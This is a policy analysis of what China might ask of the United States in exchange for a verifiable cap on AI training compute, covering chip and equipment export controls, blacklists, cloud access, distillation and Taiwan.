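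HBM sits right beside the processor. An AI chip needs such fast memory because a trained model is a very long list of numbers, called parameters, that the chip must read repeatedly. A simple model with 100 billion parameters of one byte each takes up 100 gigabytes, and the chip has to read all of it to write each new word for a user. An H200 reads 4,800 gigabytes per second, so it can write at most 48 words per second for that user. Faster memory would raise that limit, but a faster processor would not. Engineers can partly work around this, for example by serving many users at once or designing models that use only some of their parameters at each step, but memory remains a common bottleneck.

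The United States has barred HBM sales to China since December 2024. SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea and Micron of the United States make nearly all of it. The ban covers the Korean companies because their factories rely on American technology. The H200 has HBM built in, so the January rule lets some into China, but only as part of an American chip.

Memory may matter more to Beijing than finished chips because it would let Chinese firms complete their own chips. According to the Financial Times, Beijing was worried that the controls were hampering companies such as Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips. An H200 gives a Chinese AI company more computing power but takes a sale away from Huawei, whereas imported memory adds computing power by helping Huawei complete its chips. Imported memory also leaves China dependent on foreign suppliers, but companies can stockpile it.

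China's need for foreign HBM may not last. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper, describes China as unable to make HBM at scale. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University agrees that China lags in most of the hardest parts of chipmaking, but says Chinese firms have made advances in HBM (Bresnick (2026), in *U.S. Semiconductors and China’s AI Military Ambitions*). An American offer to supply HBM becomes less valuable as Chinese memory improves, so Washington would get more in return for this concession now than in a few years.

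### Lithography and other equipment

Chipmakers print circuits onto silicon with light, a step called lithography. The finest circuits need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines, which only the Dutch company ASML makes. The Netherlands has never licensed the export of one to China. Older machines use deep ultraviolet (DUV) light. The better ones, called immersion machines, pass the light through a film of water to sharpen the image. Since 2023 the Dutch government has also required export licences for the best immersion machines.

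Chinese factories still buy many of the older immersion machines and can make fairly advanced chips with them by printing the same layer several times. Bresnick calls this process highly inefficient. It takes longer and spoils more chips, so each machine yields fewer good ones.

Congress may soon restrict these machines as well. *Dutch Government Pushes Back on Proposed U.S. Limits on China’s Access* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the MATCH Act, a bill from April 2026, targets immersion DUV machines and support for machines already in China. The bill would give allies 150 days to align their controls on chipmaking equipment with American rules. If they did not, the Commerce Department would impose the restrictions itself. *美國會推 MATCH Act 擴大晶片設備禁令 歐盟艾司摩爾首當其衝* (葉, 2026) reported on 5 December that members of Congress were trying to attach the bill to the annual defence authorisation and hold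 a final vote before the holiday recess.

The bill's restrictions on support could hurt China more than its ban on sales. Lithography machines need spare parts and regular servicing by the maker's engineers, and a factory that loses both will gradually lose output. 快科技's *美拟收紧对华芯片设备出口 荷兰国会力挺ASML* (2026) reports that the bill could cover spare parts and after-sales maintenance, which would affect machines that Chinese factories have already bought.

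China accounts for about 20% of ASML's sales this year, and IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) estimated that up to $9 billion in sales was at risk. JPMorgan estimated that the controls could cut ASML's 2028 revenue by a tenth, 葉 reports. The Dutch prime minister, Rob Jetten, called the bill "extremely unwise", and the EU's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, said that allies must agree on controls. Chinese state media quoted both approvingly in *U.S. push to rein in ASML sparks backlash over long-arm jurisdiction* (People's Daily Online, 2026).

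As of December 2026, Washington could offer relief on equipment in two ways. It could drop the MATCH Act, so that Chinese factories could keep buying and repairing DUV machines. Beijing might well refuse to treat this as a concession, because it would only preserve the current situation. Washington could go much further and let China buy EUV machines, which would allow Chinese firms to print the most advanced circuits directly, but no American official has suggested this.

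Washington would need other governments' help to deliver either version, since Dutch and Japanese companies make much of the equipment. That help should not be hard to get. The Dutch government has complained for months about being pushed into tighter rules and would probably welcome a chance for its companies to keep selling.

### A promise of no new controls

In the short run, Beijing may most want a freeze on new controls. Ryan Hass, who advised Barack Obama on China, said before the Shenzhen summit that the Chinese wanted to prolong the current "fragile stability" as long as possible, according to The Business Times' *AI chips, rare earths and trade* (2026). Washington could also agree to a freeze without giving up any hardware.

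Its weakness is that nobody has agreed what counts as new. Beijing condemned the November rule as a breach of the two sides' understandings, but the Bureau of Industry and Security's notice, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), presents it as a way to enforce existing restrictions. Both descriptions are defensible because the rule closes a gap in the old controls by adding requirements, including licences for sales of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) reports that companies with sales under way have 90 days to obtain the licences.

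The same notice states that the Treasury and the National Security Council directed the writing of the rule. If Chinese officials ask Bessent for a freeze, they will be negotiating with someone whose department just helped write the latest control.

A president also cannot make this promise on behalf of Congress. Besides the MATCH Act, senators have proposed bills that would let Congress review licences for advanced AI chips (Tang, 2026, *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI*). The mood in Washington hardened in November when Jensen Huang, the strongest advocate there of selling AI hardware to China, resigned as Nvidia's chief executive after scrutiny of his ties to a Chinese executive. Lawmakers who favour tougher controls used the affair to push three bills. When European officials complained about the MATCH Act, the White House told them Congress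 was acting on its own, 葉 reports. The White House would probably give Chinese officials the same answer if a freeze collapsed.

In April, China's cabinet, the State Council, issued regulations that allow countermeasures when a foreign government unlawfully applies its own rules outside its territory. China could use these regulations against companies that comply with the MATCH Act.

### What Washington could take back

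Each concession leaves China with something different if a later American government changes its mind.

| Concession | What China would keep | What China would lose |
|---|---|---|
| Finished AI chips | Chips already delivered, useful for several years | Further deliveries and every later generation |
| High-bandwidth memory | Stacks in storage or already inside Chinese chips | New supply, once the stock ran out |
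| DUV or EUV machines | The machines, and the skill of the people who run them | Spare parts, servicing and newer models |
| No new controls | Nothing | The whole benefit, on the day of the next rule |

Washington can reverse course quickly because American law lets the Bureau of Industry and Security change export rules without advance notice or public comment. The bureau used that power for both the easing in January and the tightening in November. Bresnick thinks Chinese leaders assume that Washington could cut off chips at any time, and that a temporary pause in the controls does not change their plans. If so, they will discount any promise that depends on the goodwill of the next administration and prefer goods they can keep, especially chipmaking machines, which last longest.

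Washington, by contrast, would want concessions it could withdraw, because China could also go back on an AI limit. A Chinese laboratory could resume a forbidden training run in a day, but a lithography machine exported to China in return for the limit would keep printing chips for a decade or more. Memory would be easier to trade because factories use it up as they build chips. Washington could release it in instalments, each after a successful inspection, and stop if China broke the terms. It could do the same with finished chips, though a cutoff would take longer to have an effect. With equipment, this would work only for spare parts and servicing.

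### What relief is worth to Beijing now

Washington has already offered China finished chips. It cleared ten Chinese firms to buy Nvidia's H200, and allowed ByteDance and Tencent to take up to 100,000 each. By August each had received about 10,000, according to Reuters' *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026). Chinese regulators wanted both companies to keep the rest outside the mainland, to support Chinese chipmakers.

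Beijing had loosened its policy a little in July. The Straits Times' *China to let AI firms buy Nvidia H200s, Information says* (2026) describes a system in which companies must say how many chips they want and why, and total approvals may be below 200,000. Analysts told Feng (*Game-changer?*, 2026) that Beijing wanted to ease a training bottleneck temporarily while remaining focused on self-sufficiency.

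By November about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports, AsiaOne reports. The "paucity of orders" that Bessent mentioned is therefore mainly due to the Chinese government's reluctance to import the chips. Chinese companies want American chips badly enough to pay triple for them through intermediaries. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent have also ordered more than 3 million of a weaker Nvidia graphics card that American rules allow, at a combined list price above $35 billion.

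China is not refusing the chips because it has enough of its own. Estimates of its domestic output vary with what the writers compare:

| Source | Comparison for 2026 | Chinese share |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Huawei's output of computing power against Nvidia's | 4%, falling to 2% in 2027 |
| McGuire | China's output against that of US firms | About 2% |
| Bresnick | Huawei's newest chips against its US competitors' output | Under 1% |

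The second estimate comes from Chris McGuire, who led American policy on AI and China in Biden's National Security Council (McGuire, in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*). All three sources favour strict controls, and a low estimate of Chinese output supports their case that the controls work. Still, no one has published a figure that puts Chinese output near American levels, and Bessent, who has less reason to overstate the controls' effect, said in November that Chinese chips were probably "many years behind".

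Bresnick's figure is based on reports that Huawei will make roughly 750,000 of its newest AI chips in 2026. In its September 2025 roadmap, Huawei promised that these chips would have a total processing performance of about 8,000, half that of an H200. On those numbers, the H200s that Beijing is leaving in Hong Kong warehouses have about one and a half times the computing power of all those Huawei chips combined.

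This suggests that Beijing cares a great deal about protecting its chip industry, or is deeply worried about depending on an American supplier. It has told data centre operators to buy more than half of their chips from Chinese producers, according to Bresnick. Beijing may instead be hiding its interest to get better terms, and it can use the stored chips whenever it changes its mind. Either way, offering more H200s would gain Washington very little.

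A binding cap on training compute would make a U.S. offer of these chips even less valuable to China. Beijing has been approving H200s for training and telling companies to run their finished models on Chinese chips, so the cap would restrict the one use for which it lets the chips in.

Nobody has tested whether Beijing would turn down Blackwell chips, because Washington has never offered them. They are far ahead of anything Huawei makes, so the case for letting them in would be stronger. But Beijing would have the same reasons for caution, since Washington could do more damage by cutting off Chinese companies that had built their systems around Blackwell.

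Beijing has more reason to want relief on equipment than on chips, because imported equipment helps Chinese chipmakers while imported chips compete with them. It still wants to buy less equipment from abroad, and has told chip factories to get half of their tools from Chinese suppliers. But Bresnick finds that China has been unable to reduce its dependence on foreign firms for advanced lithography machines. Anthropic lists lack of access to EUV machines, and to servicing for DUV machines, among the things that keep Chinese chipmakers from catching up. Self-reliance has therefore reduced what Beijing would concede for finished chips more than what it would concede for lithography and, for now, memory.

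Relief from controls on chipmaking equipment, the concession Beijing would value most, would make an AI limit harder to check. Washington can count the chips Nvidia sells to China because sales records exist and a laboratory has tested samples of each shipment. It cannot count chips made in Chinese factories the same way. More equipment would let those factories make more chips, and Washington would need inspectors inside the factories to keep track.

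### The dispute over chips for safety

American analysts disagree about whether Washington should trade any of this for AI commitments. The journalist Sebastian Mallaby, a senior fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, thinks it should consider loosening export controls in return for a pact on AI safety. According to Domino Theory, he regards the controls as "an act of aggression" and points out that they did not stop China from building powerful AI, so Washington should not treat them as non-negotiable.

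Mallaby's second reason also weakens the case for the trade. If controls do little, lifting them does little for China, and Beijing has no reason to accept a cap in return. His argument works better if the controls do harm without achieving their purpose, for instance by raising Chinese companies' costs and worsening relations while leaving the gap between the two countries' models about the same.

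McGuire, Mallaby's colleague at the council, explains the small gap differently. He puts China eight months behind and attributes its progress largely to American technology, which Chinese firms buy legally, smuggle, rent abroad or use to make their own chips. In his view, the United States has never really tried strict controls, and it should close the loopholes and extend its lead to 18 or 24 months. He argues that Beijing now thinks it can catch up, so it will treat safety talks as a way to get chips and will not keep any promise that slows it down. If Beijing saw a wide and growing gap and felt threatened by American AI, he thinks it would want limits on American AI and would accept some on its own.

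McGuire's own evidence gives some reason to doubt his prediction. He writes that Chinese military strategists see arms control as a way for great powers to protect their advantages, and believe that concessions to Washington helped weaken the Soviet Union. People who think this way might respond to a wider gap by refusing any limit until they had closed it. McGuire also says that no agreement could be verified today, but expects that superior American models would let Washington catch violations later. He may be right, but he does not explain how the models would do this.

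Anthropic also wants tighter controls, which would help its business by leaving its Chinese competitors with fewer chips. Its argument still deserves attention. Anthropic says that if Chinese and American developers are level, each will rush out products with less testing, and governments will hesitate to regulate for fear of falling behind. It believes a lead of 12 to 24 months would give the United States room to be careful and more influence over safety in China. It adds that only 3 of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety test results as of last year.

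The argument assumes that American developers would use a lead to proceed more cautiously. They might instead move faster, since they are also racing one another, and Anthropic's paper proposes no mechanism to stop them.

Paul Triolo, a partner at the consultancy DGA Group, raised a different objection. According to Domino Theory, he wrote that Anthropic had not explained why deeper cooperation on safety would survive a harsher effort to hold China back. He also thought that publicly describing Chinese progress as a result of theft and loopholes would make technical talks harder. The record since then is mixed. Xi endorsed AI cooperation three days after the November rule, which suggests that modest talks can survive a new control. Triolo's worry is stronger for a binding limit, because China would have to admit inspectors from the country trying to hold it back.

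Singer, who also rejects trading chips for safety, is less pessimistic than McGuire about Chinese motives. He considers a grand bargain on AI neither realistic nor desirable, but thinks a narrow conversation about extreme risks has become possible. His proposal is far more limited than a cap, so it leaves open what would persuade Beijing to accept one.

MacCarthy and Schonander want export controls kept out of the AI talks, with any discussion of them held separately. They likewise argue that Washington should not use safety talks to hold back Chinese models, for instance by pressing China to restrict the open-source models its AI industry is built on.

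It would be hard to keep AI limits and chip controls separate, because Bessent and He Lifeng handle both. If they negotiated a cap on AI, they could leave chips off the agenda, but each would know what the other wanted on chips at the next meeting.

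## Blacklists, cloud computing and access to AI models

Even if Washington refused to discuss chips in talks on an AI limit, Chinese negotiators could ask it to take Chinese companies off its blacklists, to let them rent American chips abroad and use American AI models, or to share what American engineers know about making AI safe or more capable. Washington could reverse some of these concessions quickly. It can put a company back on a list in a day and make data centres stop serving Chinese customers within months, but it cannot take back a method that Chinese engineers have learned.

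### The Entity List and the ownership rule

The Entity List is the US Commerce Department's list of foreign organisations that may not receive controlled goods without a licence. It includes Huawei (since 2019), the chipmaker SMIC (2020) and Zhipu, one of China's leading AI developers (January 2025). For companies like these, the restriction covers ordinary American software and spare parts as well as AI chips.

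The Commerce Department can remove a company from its blacklist by publishing a rule, without asking Congress. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Export Restrictions Lifted for Chinese Entities* describes how the department removed a Chinese company that had promised stricter compliance, after deciding it no longer posed a significant risk. Under the department's regulations, however, the State, Defense and Energy departments also vote, and a removal must be unanimous, so the Pentagon can block one unless the president steps in. Beijing knows such a concession is possible because the Biden administration removed a Chinese police institute in 2023 as part of a deal on fentanyl.

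Huawei would be harder to remove. Under a December 2019 law, the commerce secretary must first certify to Congress, among other things, that the company has resolved the sanctions charges behind its listing. Beijing would probably value Huawei's removal more than any other company's, but an American negotiator could not simply promise it.

A company on the Entity List could once avoid the restrictions by ordering through a subsidiary with a different name. In September 2025 the Commerce Department closed this gap with a rule that extended the restrictions to any firm at least half owned by listed companies. The rule adds the listed companies' shares together, so a firm owned 30% by one and 20% by another faces the same restrictions as its owners, although neither controls it.

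The ownership rule was in force for six weeks. After Trump and Xi met in Busan, Washington suspended it for a year, and in exchange China suspended its new controls on rare earths, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *BIS Issues One Year Suspension of Affiliates Rule Expansion* (2025). The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) extended the suspension until 10 January 2027.

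China announced matching extensions for its own blacklists on the day the American extension took effect. Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026) reports that Beijing would suspend for two more months a ban on selling those organisations goods with both civilian and military uses. Xinhua's *China extends suspension of unreliable entity list measures on certain U.S. firms* (2026) reports the same extension for a separate list that had barred 11 American organisations from trading with China or making new investments there.

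Beijing is therefore already getting relief from the ownership rule in exchange for minerals and relief from its own lists, so it has little reason to accept an AI limit for the same thing. It might still ask for permanent repeal, since Chinese companies can hardly plan around a two-month suspension. Washington would give up only a threat by repealing the rule, and Chinese officials would probably see it that way, because the rule was so new when Washington suspended it.

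### The Pentagon's list and limits on investment

In 2021 Congress told the Pentagon to publish a list of Chinese companies linked to China's military. On 8 June 2026, just over three weeks after Trump's state visit to Beijing, the Pentagon added Alibaba, Baidu, the carmaker BYD and the robot maker Unitree, bringing the total to 188. Companies on the list cannot win US defence contracts and their reputations may suffer, according to ABC News' *Pentagon adds tech giant Alibaba, electric car maker BYD* (2026). They can still do business in the United States and buy American chips. Tencent has been on the list since January 2025, but Washington has cleared it to buy Nvidia's H200.

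China's embassy accused the United States of "making discriminatory lists to go after Chinese companies" and called for a fair environment. The list's direct effects are small, so Beijing may object more to what could follow. Liu (2026) reports in *Pentagon blacklist raises spectre of investment curbs for Chinese tech firms* that legal experts think the list could lead to limits on the companies' access to American investment. Liu also reports that the memory-chip makers CXMT and YMTC came off the list in February, which angered China hawks in Washington, but were back on it by June.

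US limits on outbound investment began with an executive order that President Biden signed in 2023. In December 2025 Congress widened the limits and put them into law, so a president can no longer revoke them alone. The law covers five sectors, including AI, semiconductors and supercomputing, but leaves the technical definitions to the treasury secretary, according to *Treasury Proposes Rule to Implement COINS Act Outbound Investment Curbs* (2026).

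Those definitions affect whether obeying an AI limit would open a Chinese company to American investment. The rules in force since January 2025 ban American investment in a Chinese company's AI mainly if the system took more than 10^25 FLOP to train or is meant for military, intelligence or mass surveillance use. A Chinese company that obeyed the 10^24 FLOP cap in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would avoid the ban based on computing power without any further concession from Washington. But in October the Treasury proposed to prohibit investment in Chinese companies that develop any AI system, according to WilmerHale's *Treasury Proposes Major Expansion of Outbound Investment Rules* (2026). Under that rule, obeying the cap would not exempt a company. The Treasury is taking comments until 7 December and could still restore a threshold.

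According to *US Treasury proposes a rule to crack down on high-tech investments* (Wiseman and Tang, 2026), the proposal would exempt investments of $50,000 or less and many financial investments, including stock purchases. American money could therefore still reach Chinese AI through the stock market. Start-ups that have not yet gone public would lose the most.

Bessent, who leads the American side of the AI dialogue, also put forward the investment rule. Reva Goujon and Juliana Bouchaud argue in Rhodium Group's *Bessent Takes a Big Swing with Outbound Investment Controls* (2026) that the rule confirms that rivalry over technology will set "hard limits" on Trump's readiness to make deals. The November rule on chips, which came two weeks later, supports their view. But the ownership rule remains suspended, which shows that some controls are still negotiable.

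| Restriction | Who can lift it | What a US negotiator could promise |
|---|---|---|
| Entity List | Commerce Department, if the other departments agree | Removal of most companies, but not Huawei |
| Ownership rule | Commerce Department | Full repeal |
| Pentagon's list | Pentagon for one company, Congress for the whole list | Removal of a company whose military links the Pentagon no longer finds |
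| Investment limits | Treasury can narrow them, only Congress can end them | Looser definitions |

### Renting American chips abroad

A company that cannot buy advanced chips may be able to rent them through cloud computing, using machines in someone else's data centre over the internet without taking possession of them. Since November 2023 a seller has needed a US licence to ship advanced chips to a company headquartered in China, even if the delivery goes to a subsidiary elsewhere. But a Malaysian operator, for example, could buy the chips and rent them to the same Chinese company. American officials concluded in 2009, and confirmed in 2014, that providing computing power this way was not an export, as Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) explains.

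The rule of 16 November 2026 ended that arrangement for large customers. It requires a licence for chip sales to Brazil and four Southeast Asian countries, where the Commerce Department thinks buyers are likely to pass the chips on. Companies with American headquarters are exempt if the seller reports the transactions. The rule also requires a licence for chips going to a data centre in any country if they will supply a large amount of computing power to a company headquartered in Macau or in a country under an American arms embargo, such as China.

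The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) exempts the recommendation systems that online shops and social media companies use. Data centres that already serve Chinese companies on a large scale have until mid-February to get a licence. An operator that bought its chips for other customers also needs a licence if it later rents them to Chinese customers.

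Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) puts the threshold at 12 million units of total processing performance, the measure that the January chip rule also uses. That is about 760 H200s or 330 Blackwell chips. Data centres that work as one system are counted together. Using 16-bit arithmetic at a third of their theoretical speed, either set of chips would carry out 10^24 operations in about 46 days. Under a cap of 10^24 FLOP, a Chinese company could therefore rent enough computing power for its largest permitted training run without anyone needing a licence. It would want more computing power mainly to run finished models for its customers.

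The Chinese foreign ministry called the rule economic coercion and accused Washington of "long-arm jurisdiction", Beijing's term for applying American law on other countries' territory. The second charge fits this rule better than the older chip controls, because the rule can stop a deal between a Malaysian company and a Chinese one over machines that never leave Malaysia. Beijing would probably ask Washington to withdraw the rule. The Commerce Department could do that without Congress, or leave the rule in place and quietly approve more licences, since it reviews applications case by case.

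For Washington, rented computing power would be a better thing to trade for an AI limit than chips or machines. The operator can measure each customer's use and cut off anyone who breaks the terms, and no hardware goes to China. Those advantages would make the offer less attractive to Beijing, which already worries about depending on American suppliers and would keep nothing if the deal fell apart.

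### Access to American models

The strongest American models run on their makers' servers, so customers use them over the internet without holding a copy. According to Wiley, the Bureau of Industry and Security has long held that foreigners who use software this way are not receiving an export, as long as they cannot download it. The main barriers to Chinese use have come from the companies. OpenAI blocked access to its models from China in 2024, and in September 2025 Anthropic extended its ban to companies majority-owned by Chinese firms, wherever they operate. China's censors also block ChatGPT, so Beijing is unlikely to ask for public access.

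A customer who had a model's weights (its parameters) could run the model without its maker. In January 2025 the Biden administration created an export control on the weights of the most advanced models, but nobody enforced it. Morrison Foerster reports that the November rule removed that control. An American negotiator therefore has no such control to lift, and the companies keep their weights secret for commercial reasons. The government would have to persuade a leading model's owner before it could offer China access.

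The most plausible request is for supervised access to models that can find weaknesses in software, so that Chinese banks and telecoms networks could fix flaws before attackers exploited them. Triolo's suggestion of a shared protective umbrella is consistent with this. American companies could run the searches and send back only the list of flaws. This would help the defenders without giving anyone in China direct use of the model. But Chinese officials would then have to let an American company inspect their most sensitive systems, and they might well refuse.

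### Distillation

Direct access carries another risk for American companies, because a customer can use a model's answers to train a competitor through distillation. A developer sends a strong model many questions, collects its answers, preferably with the reasoning written out, and trains a weaker model to produce similar ones. The developer doesn't need the strong model's weights or knowledge of its training. Companies also routinely distill their own models. DeepSeek, for example, released small models that it had distilled from R1.

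American companies object when rivals train on their models' output without permission. In January 2025, OpenAI said it had evidence that DeepSeek had done this. In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese developers, Moonshot and MiniMax, of conducting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Outsiders cannot check these figures, and the accusation helps Anthropic's case for tighter controls on China. But 16 million exchanges contain little text compared with the trillions of words used to train a large model, so if the figure is right, the developers wanted particular skills, such as programming.

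Distillation, which trains a new model on an older model's answers, would weaken a compute cap. A developer could stay within the cap while distilling a model that had taken far more computing power to train, and the new model would inherit some of the older one's abilities. States would have to forbid this or count the older model's training towards the total. Washington has more reason than Beijing to ask for such a rule, since Chinese developers have more to gain from American models than American developers have from Chinese ones. Beijing would therefore have a concession to offer. It could promise to punish Chinese companies that distil American models without permission, and it might ask for licensed access to those models in return. American companies could partly check the promise by watching for suspicious accounts, although they would find it hard to prove who was behind them.

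### Safety methods and algorithms

Knowledge useful for an AI limit ranges from harmless to dangerous to share. Methods for testing models are the easiest to share and are already on the AI dialogue's agenda. But a good test of whether a model can help someone build a biological weapon contains hard questions and their correct answers, which would also help a weapon builder. The two governments could share how they design and score such a test while keeping their own questions secret.

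Methods for making models behave are harder to separate from commercial advantage. A technique that makes a model follow instructions more reliably makes it both safer and a better product. An American company would be reluctant to give such a technique to a Chinese competitor, and the US government has no simple way to compel it. Chinese developers, by contrast, often publish their methods and weights, and Beijing could argue that American companies have been learning from China for free.

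Beijing could argue that an equal cap on computing power is unfair if American developers have better algorithms, because they would remain ahead by getting more capable models from the same number of operations. Sharing the algorithms would answer that complaint, and *AI 2040*, a published scenario of an AI deal, includes it. But sharing would also make the models on both sides more capable, so the states would have to lower the cap to keep the same margin of safety. The draft by Scher and colleagues instead restricts research into better algorithms. Chinese negotiators might find that easier to accept if it stopped the American lead in algorithms from growing.

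Inspections would pass some technical knowledge between the two countries even without an agreement to share it. Inspectors who check that a data centre is running an existing model and not training a new one have to learn something about the code. Both governments would want to limit what inspectors saw, and China might insist that monitoring devices report only a yes or no.

### Which requests an AI limit would justify

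By one test, a request is tactical, in Haas's sense, if the limit neither changes the reason for the American restriction nor needs the concession in order to work. Requests for removal from the lists are mostly tactical by this test. The United States listed Huawei over sanctions on Iran and SMIC over its links to China's military, and a cap on training would not settle either matter. There is a small exception if inspectors wanted to install American monitoring devices in a listed company's data centre, because the supplier would need an export licence and a deal would have to provide for it. Investment is a closer case, because Washington once tied its investment ban to training compute and could do so again.

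China would have a stronger case for asking the United States to ease its rule on rented computing power. The Commerce Department justifies the rule as a way to keep Chinese companies from training advanced models on American chips. A cap on training that inspectors could verify would serve the same purpose, and it would have to count the computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad anyway. But this argument covers only part of the rule, because the department also worries about Chinese companies running advanced models for military and intelligence purposes, which a cap on training would not prevent.

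Shared testing methods are the easiest to justify, since two states cannot enforce a common limit on capability if they measure it differently. Chinese officials have put much more public effort into fighting the blacklists and chip rules than into asking for American safety methods. They may think Washington wants to share those methods anyway, so they are not worth requesting. Their public focus also suggests that their demands in a negotiation over limits would start from old trade grievances, whether or not these had much to do with AI safety.

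A tactical request can still succeed, as when Washington suspended the ownership rule in exchange for rare earths. Repealing that rule is also the concession a president could deliver most reliably, since it needs no approval from Congress, allied governments or companies. Beijing could ask for repeal in any negotiation. Its first opportunity will come before anyone has drafted an AI limit, when the suspension and the trade truce both expire on 10 January.

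## Taiwan

Taiwan is a self-governing island of 23 million people. Beijing claims it as Chinese territory, and Washington arms it without recognising it as a state. Xi put it first among his red lines, so an American negotiator has to consider whether Beijing would ask for concessions on Taiwan in return for an AI limit. It could ask for four: a change in the words Washington uses about Taiwan's independence, limits on arms sales, a promise not to fight for the island, and control of its chip factories. A president could change the wording in a single sentence but could not deliver the factories, because they belong to companies and stand on land that Washington does not govern.

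### The communiqués and the Six Assurances

American policy on Taiwan is based on three joint statements with Beijing, one law, and a set of promises to Taipei. In the Shanghai Communiqué of 1972, Washington acknowledged that Chinese people on both sides of the strait regarded Taiwan as part of China. In 1979 it recognised the government in Beijing as the only legal government of China, and acknowledged the Chinese position on Taiwan without endorsing it. Congress responded with the Taiwan Relations Act, which directs the government to make available the weapons Taiwan needs to defend itself.

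The two governments had not settled the issue of arms sales in 1979, and they returned to it in the communiqué of 17 August 1982. Washington stated that it did not seek a long-term policy of selling arms to Taiwan, that its sales would not exceed recent levels in quality or quantity, and that it intended to reduce them gradually. Beijing described peaceful reunification as its fundamental policy. The communiqué set no date for the last sale. In a secret memorandum, President Reagan made any reduction depend on China's commitment to a peaceful solution, a condition Beijing has never accepted.

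A month earlier Reagan had given Taipei the Six Assurances. The United States had not agreed to set a date for ending arms sales, to consult Beijing about them, or to revise the Taiwan Relations Act. It would not mediate between Taipei and Beijing or press Taipei to negotiate, and it had not changed its position on who holds sovereignty over the island. Bonnie Glaser and Noah Munk note in the German Marshall Fund's *A Holdup of US Arms for Taiwan* (2026) that the assurances never became law. Washington also said only that it had not agreed to consult Beijing, though people often take this as a promise never to do so.

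In Beijing's view, the United States promised in 1982 to limit and reduce its arms sales to Taiwan and has not kept its word. In 1992, for example, President George H. W. Bush sold Taiwan 150 F-16 fighters, which was hard to reconcile with that promise. If Washington offered to limit arms sales in return for an AI cap, Chinese officials could reply that it had already promised to do so.

### What the presidents said in 2026

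| Summit | What Xi said or asked | What Washington answered |
|---|---|---|
| Beijing, May | Taiwan was the most important issue and could lead to conflict. Xi raised arms sales and asked whether Trump would defend the island | Trump made no commitment and refused to say whether he would defend it |
| Washington, September | The United States should keep to the position of "opposing" independence | The ambassador to China said policy had not changed |
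| Shenzhen, November | The United States should "do the right thing" | Trump said the United States "does not support" independence, according to Xinhua |

China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published the Chinese account of the May talks in *President Xi Jinping Holds Talks with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (2026). The Washington Post quoted an anonymous official as saying that Trump moved to the next topic without responding to Xi's warning, according to the Washington Examiner's *Xi warns Trump of ‘clashes’ and ‘conflicts’ over Taiwan*. But Trump told Fox News that he and Xi had talked about Taiwan "the whole night" at dinner. Focus Taiwan's *White House fact sheet omits Taiwan in Xi-Trump talks* (2026) reported that the White House left Taiwan out of both its May readout and its September fact sheet. Most of what is known about Xi's requests therefore comes from Chinese state media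 or from Trump's conversations with reporters.

Trump and Xi seem to have spent less time on Taiwan in September. *Trump and Xi didn't 'talk much' about Taiwan* (Chew, 2026) reports that they did not discuss it in detail. By then they had already discussed it at length once, and Xi had found a more precise request.

### "Does not support" and "opposes"

American governments have said since the 1990s that they do not support Taiwan's independence. They take no position on the island's final status, provided that Beijing and Taipei settle it peacefully. Beijing wants Washington to say that it opposes independence, which would put the United States against one of the possible outcomes. Jennifer Welch, who handled China and Taiwan at the National Security Council under Biden and Trump, said that opposing independence implied an active effort, and that Beijing would use the change to weaken Taiwan's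 confidence in American support (Gan and Jiang, 2026, *Xi Jinping pushes Trump to 'oppose' Taiwan independence in rare call*).

Beijing has repeatedly asked Washington to oppose Taiwan independence. Reuters reported in 2024 that Xi had asked Biden at Woodside the year before, and that Washington had refused. Gan and Jiang report that China asked the Trump administration privately in 2025, and that Xi's appeal in September 2026 was his first to Trump in public. In Xinhua's Chinese report of that appeal, Xi asks Washington to "persist in" what he calls the correct position of opposing independence, as though Washington already held it. If Trump had let this pass with a friendly remark, Beijing could have said he agreed.

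Trump did not adopt the wording. Taiwan's deputy foreign minister said after the September summit that American policy was unchanged, according to Focus Taiwan's *U.S. Taiwan policy unchanged after Trump-Xi summit* (2026). In Shenzhen, Trump used the old formula that the United States does not support Taiwan independence, as Xinhua's *Xi says China-U.S. relations generally stable, positive* (2026) reported. Sing Tao Daily's *特朗普明確表態：不支持台獨* (2026) called this an important diplomatic result and the first time he had said so explicitly at a summit with Xi. Beijing welcomed the statement, although earlier presidents had held the same position for decades. It looked like progress partly because the State Department had removed the phrase from its website in February 2025.

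New US wording on Taiwan would be the easiest of the four concessions to deliver, since the president could change it without a vote in Congress or help from a foreign government. It would also last longer than an export licence. A later president could return to the old wording, but Chinese diplomats would keep quoting the new, as they still quote the 1982 communiqué. Washington would therefore see it as a poor trade for an AI cap. If China broke the cap, the United States could stop shipping memory chips the next day, but it could not take back the statement.

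### Arms sales as a bargaining matter

Beijing has opposed arms sales to Taiwan for decades and pressed Washington hardest this year at the May summit, according to the Associated Press article *Trump asked Xi if China wanted to buy US arms* (2026). Trump approved an $11 billion package in December 2025. A second package, worth about $14 billion, includes missiles, anti-drone weapons and air defences. Congress informally cleared it in January, but the White House has not yet taken the next step of formally notifying Congress.

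Trump said in the Fox interview that he was holding the package "in abeyance", that it "depends on China", and that it was "a very good negotiating chip for us", according to Senate Democrats' *TRANSCRIPT* (2026) of the broadcast. When a reporter on the flight home asked him about Reagan's assurance on consulting Beijing, Trump replied that the 1980s were a long time ago and that he and Xi had discussed the sales "in great detail", as Senate Democrats also recorded. His officials instead attribute the delay to the war with Iran, which has used up American munitions, and David Perdue, the ambassador to China, told CNBC that Trump had not changed policy, including on the Taiwan Relations Act, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Taipei official*.

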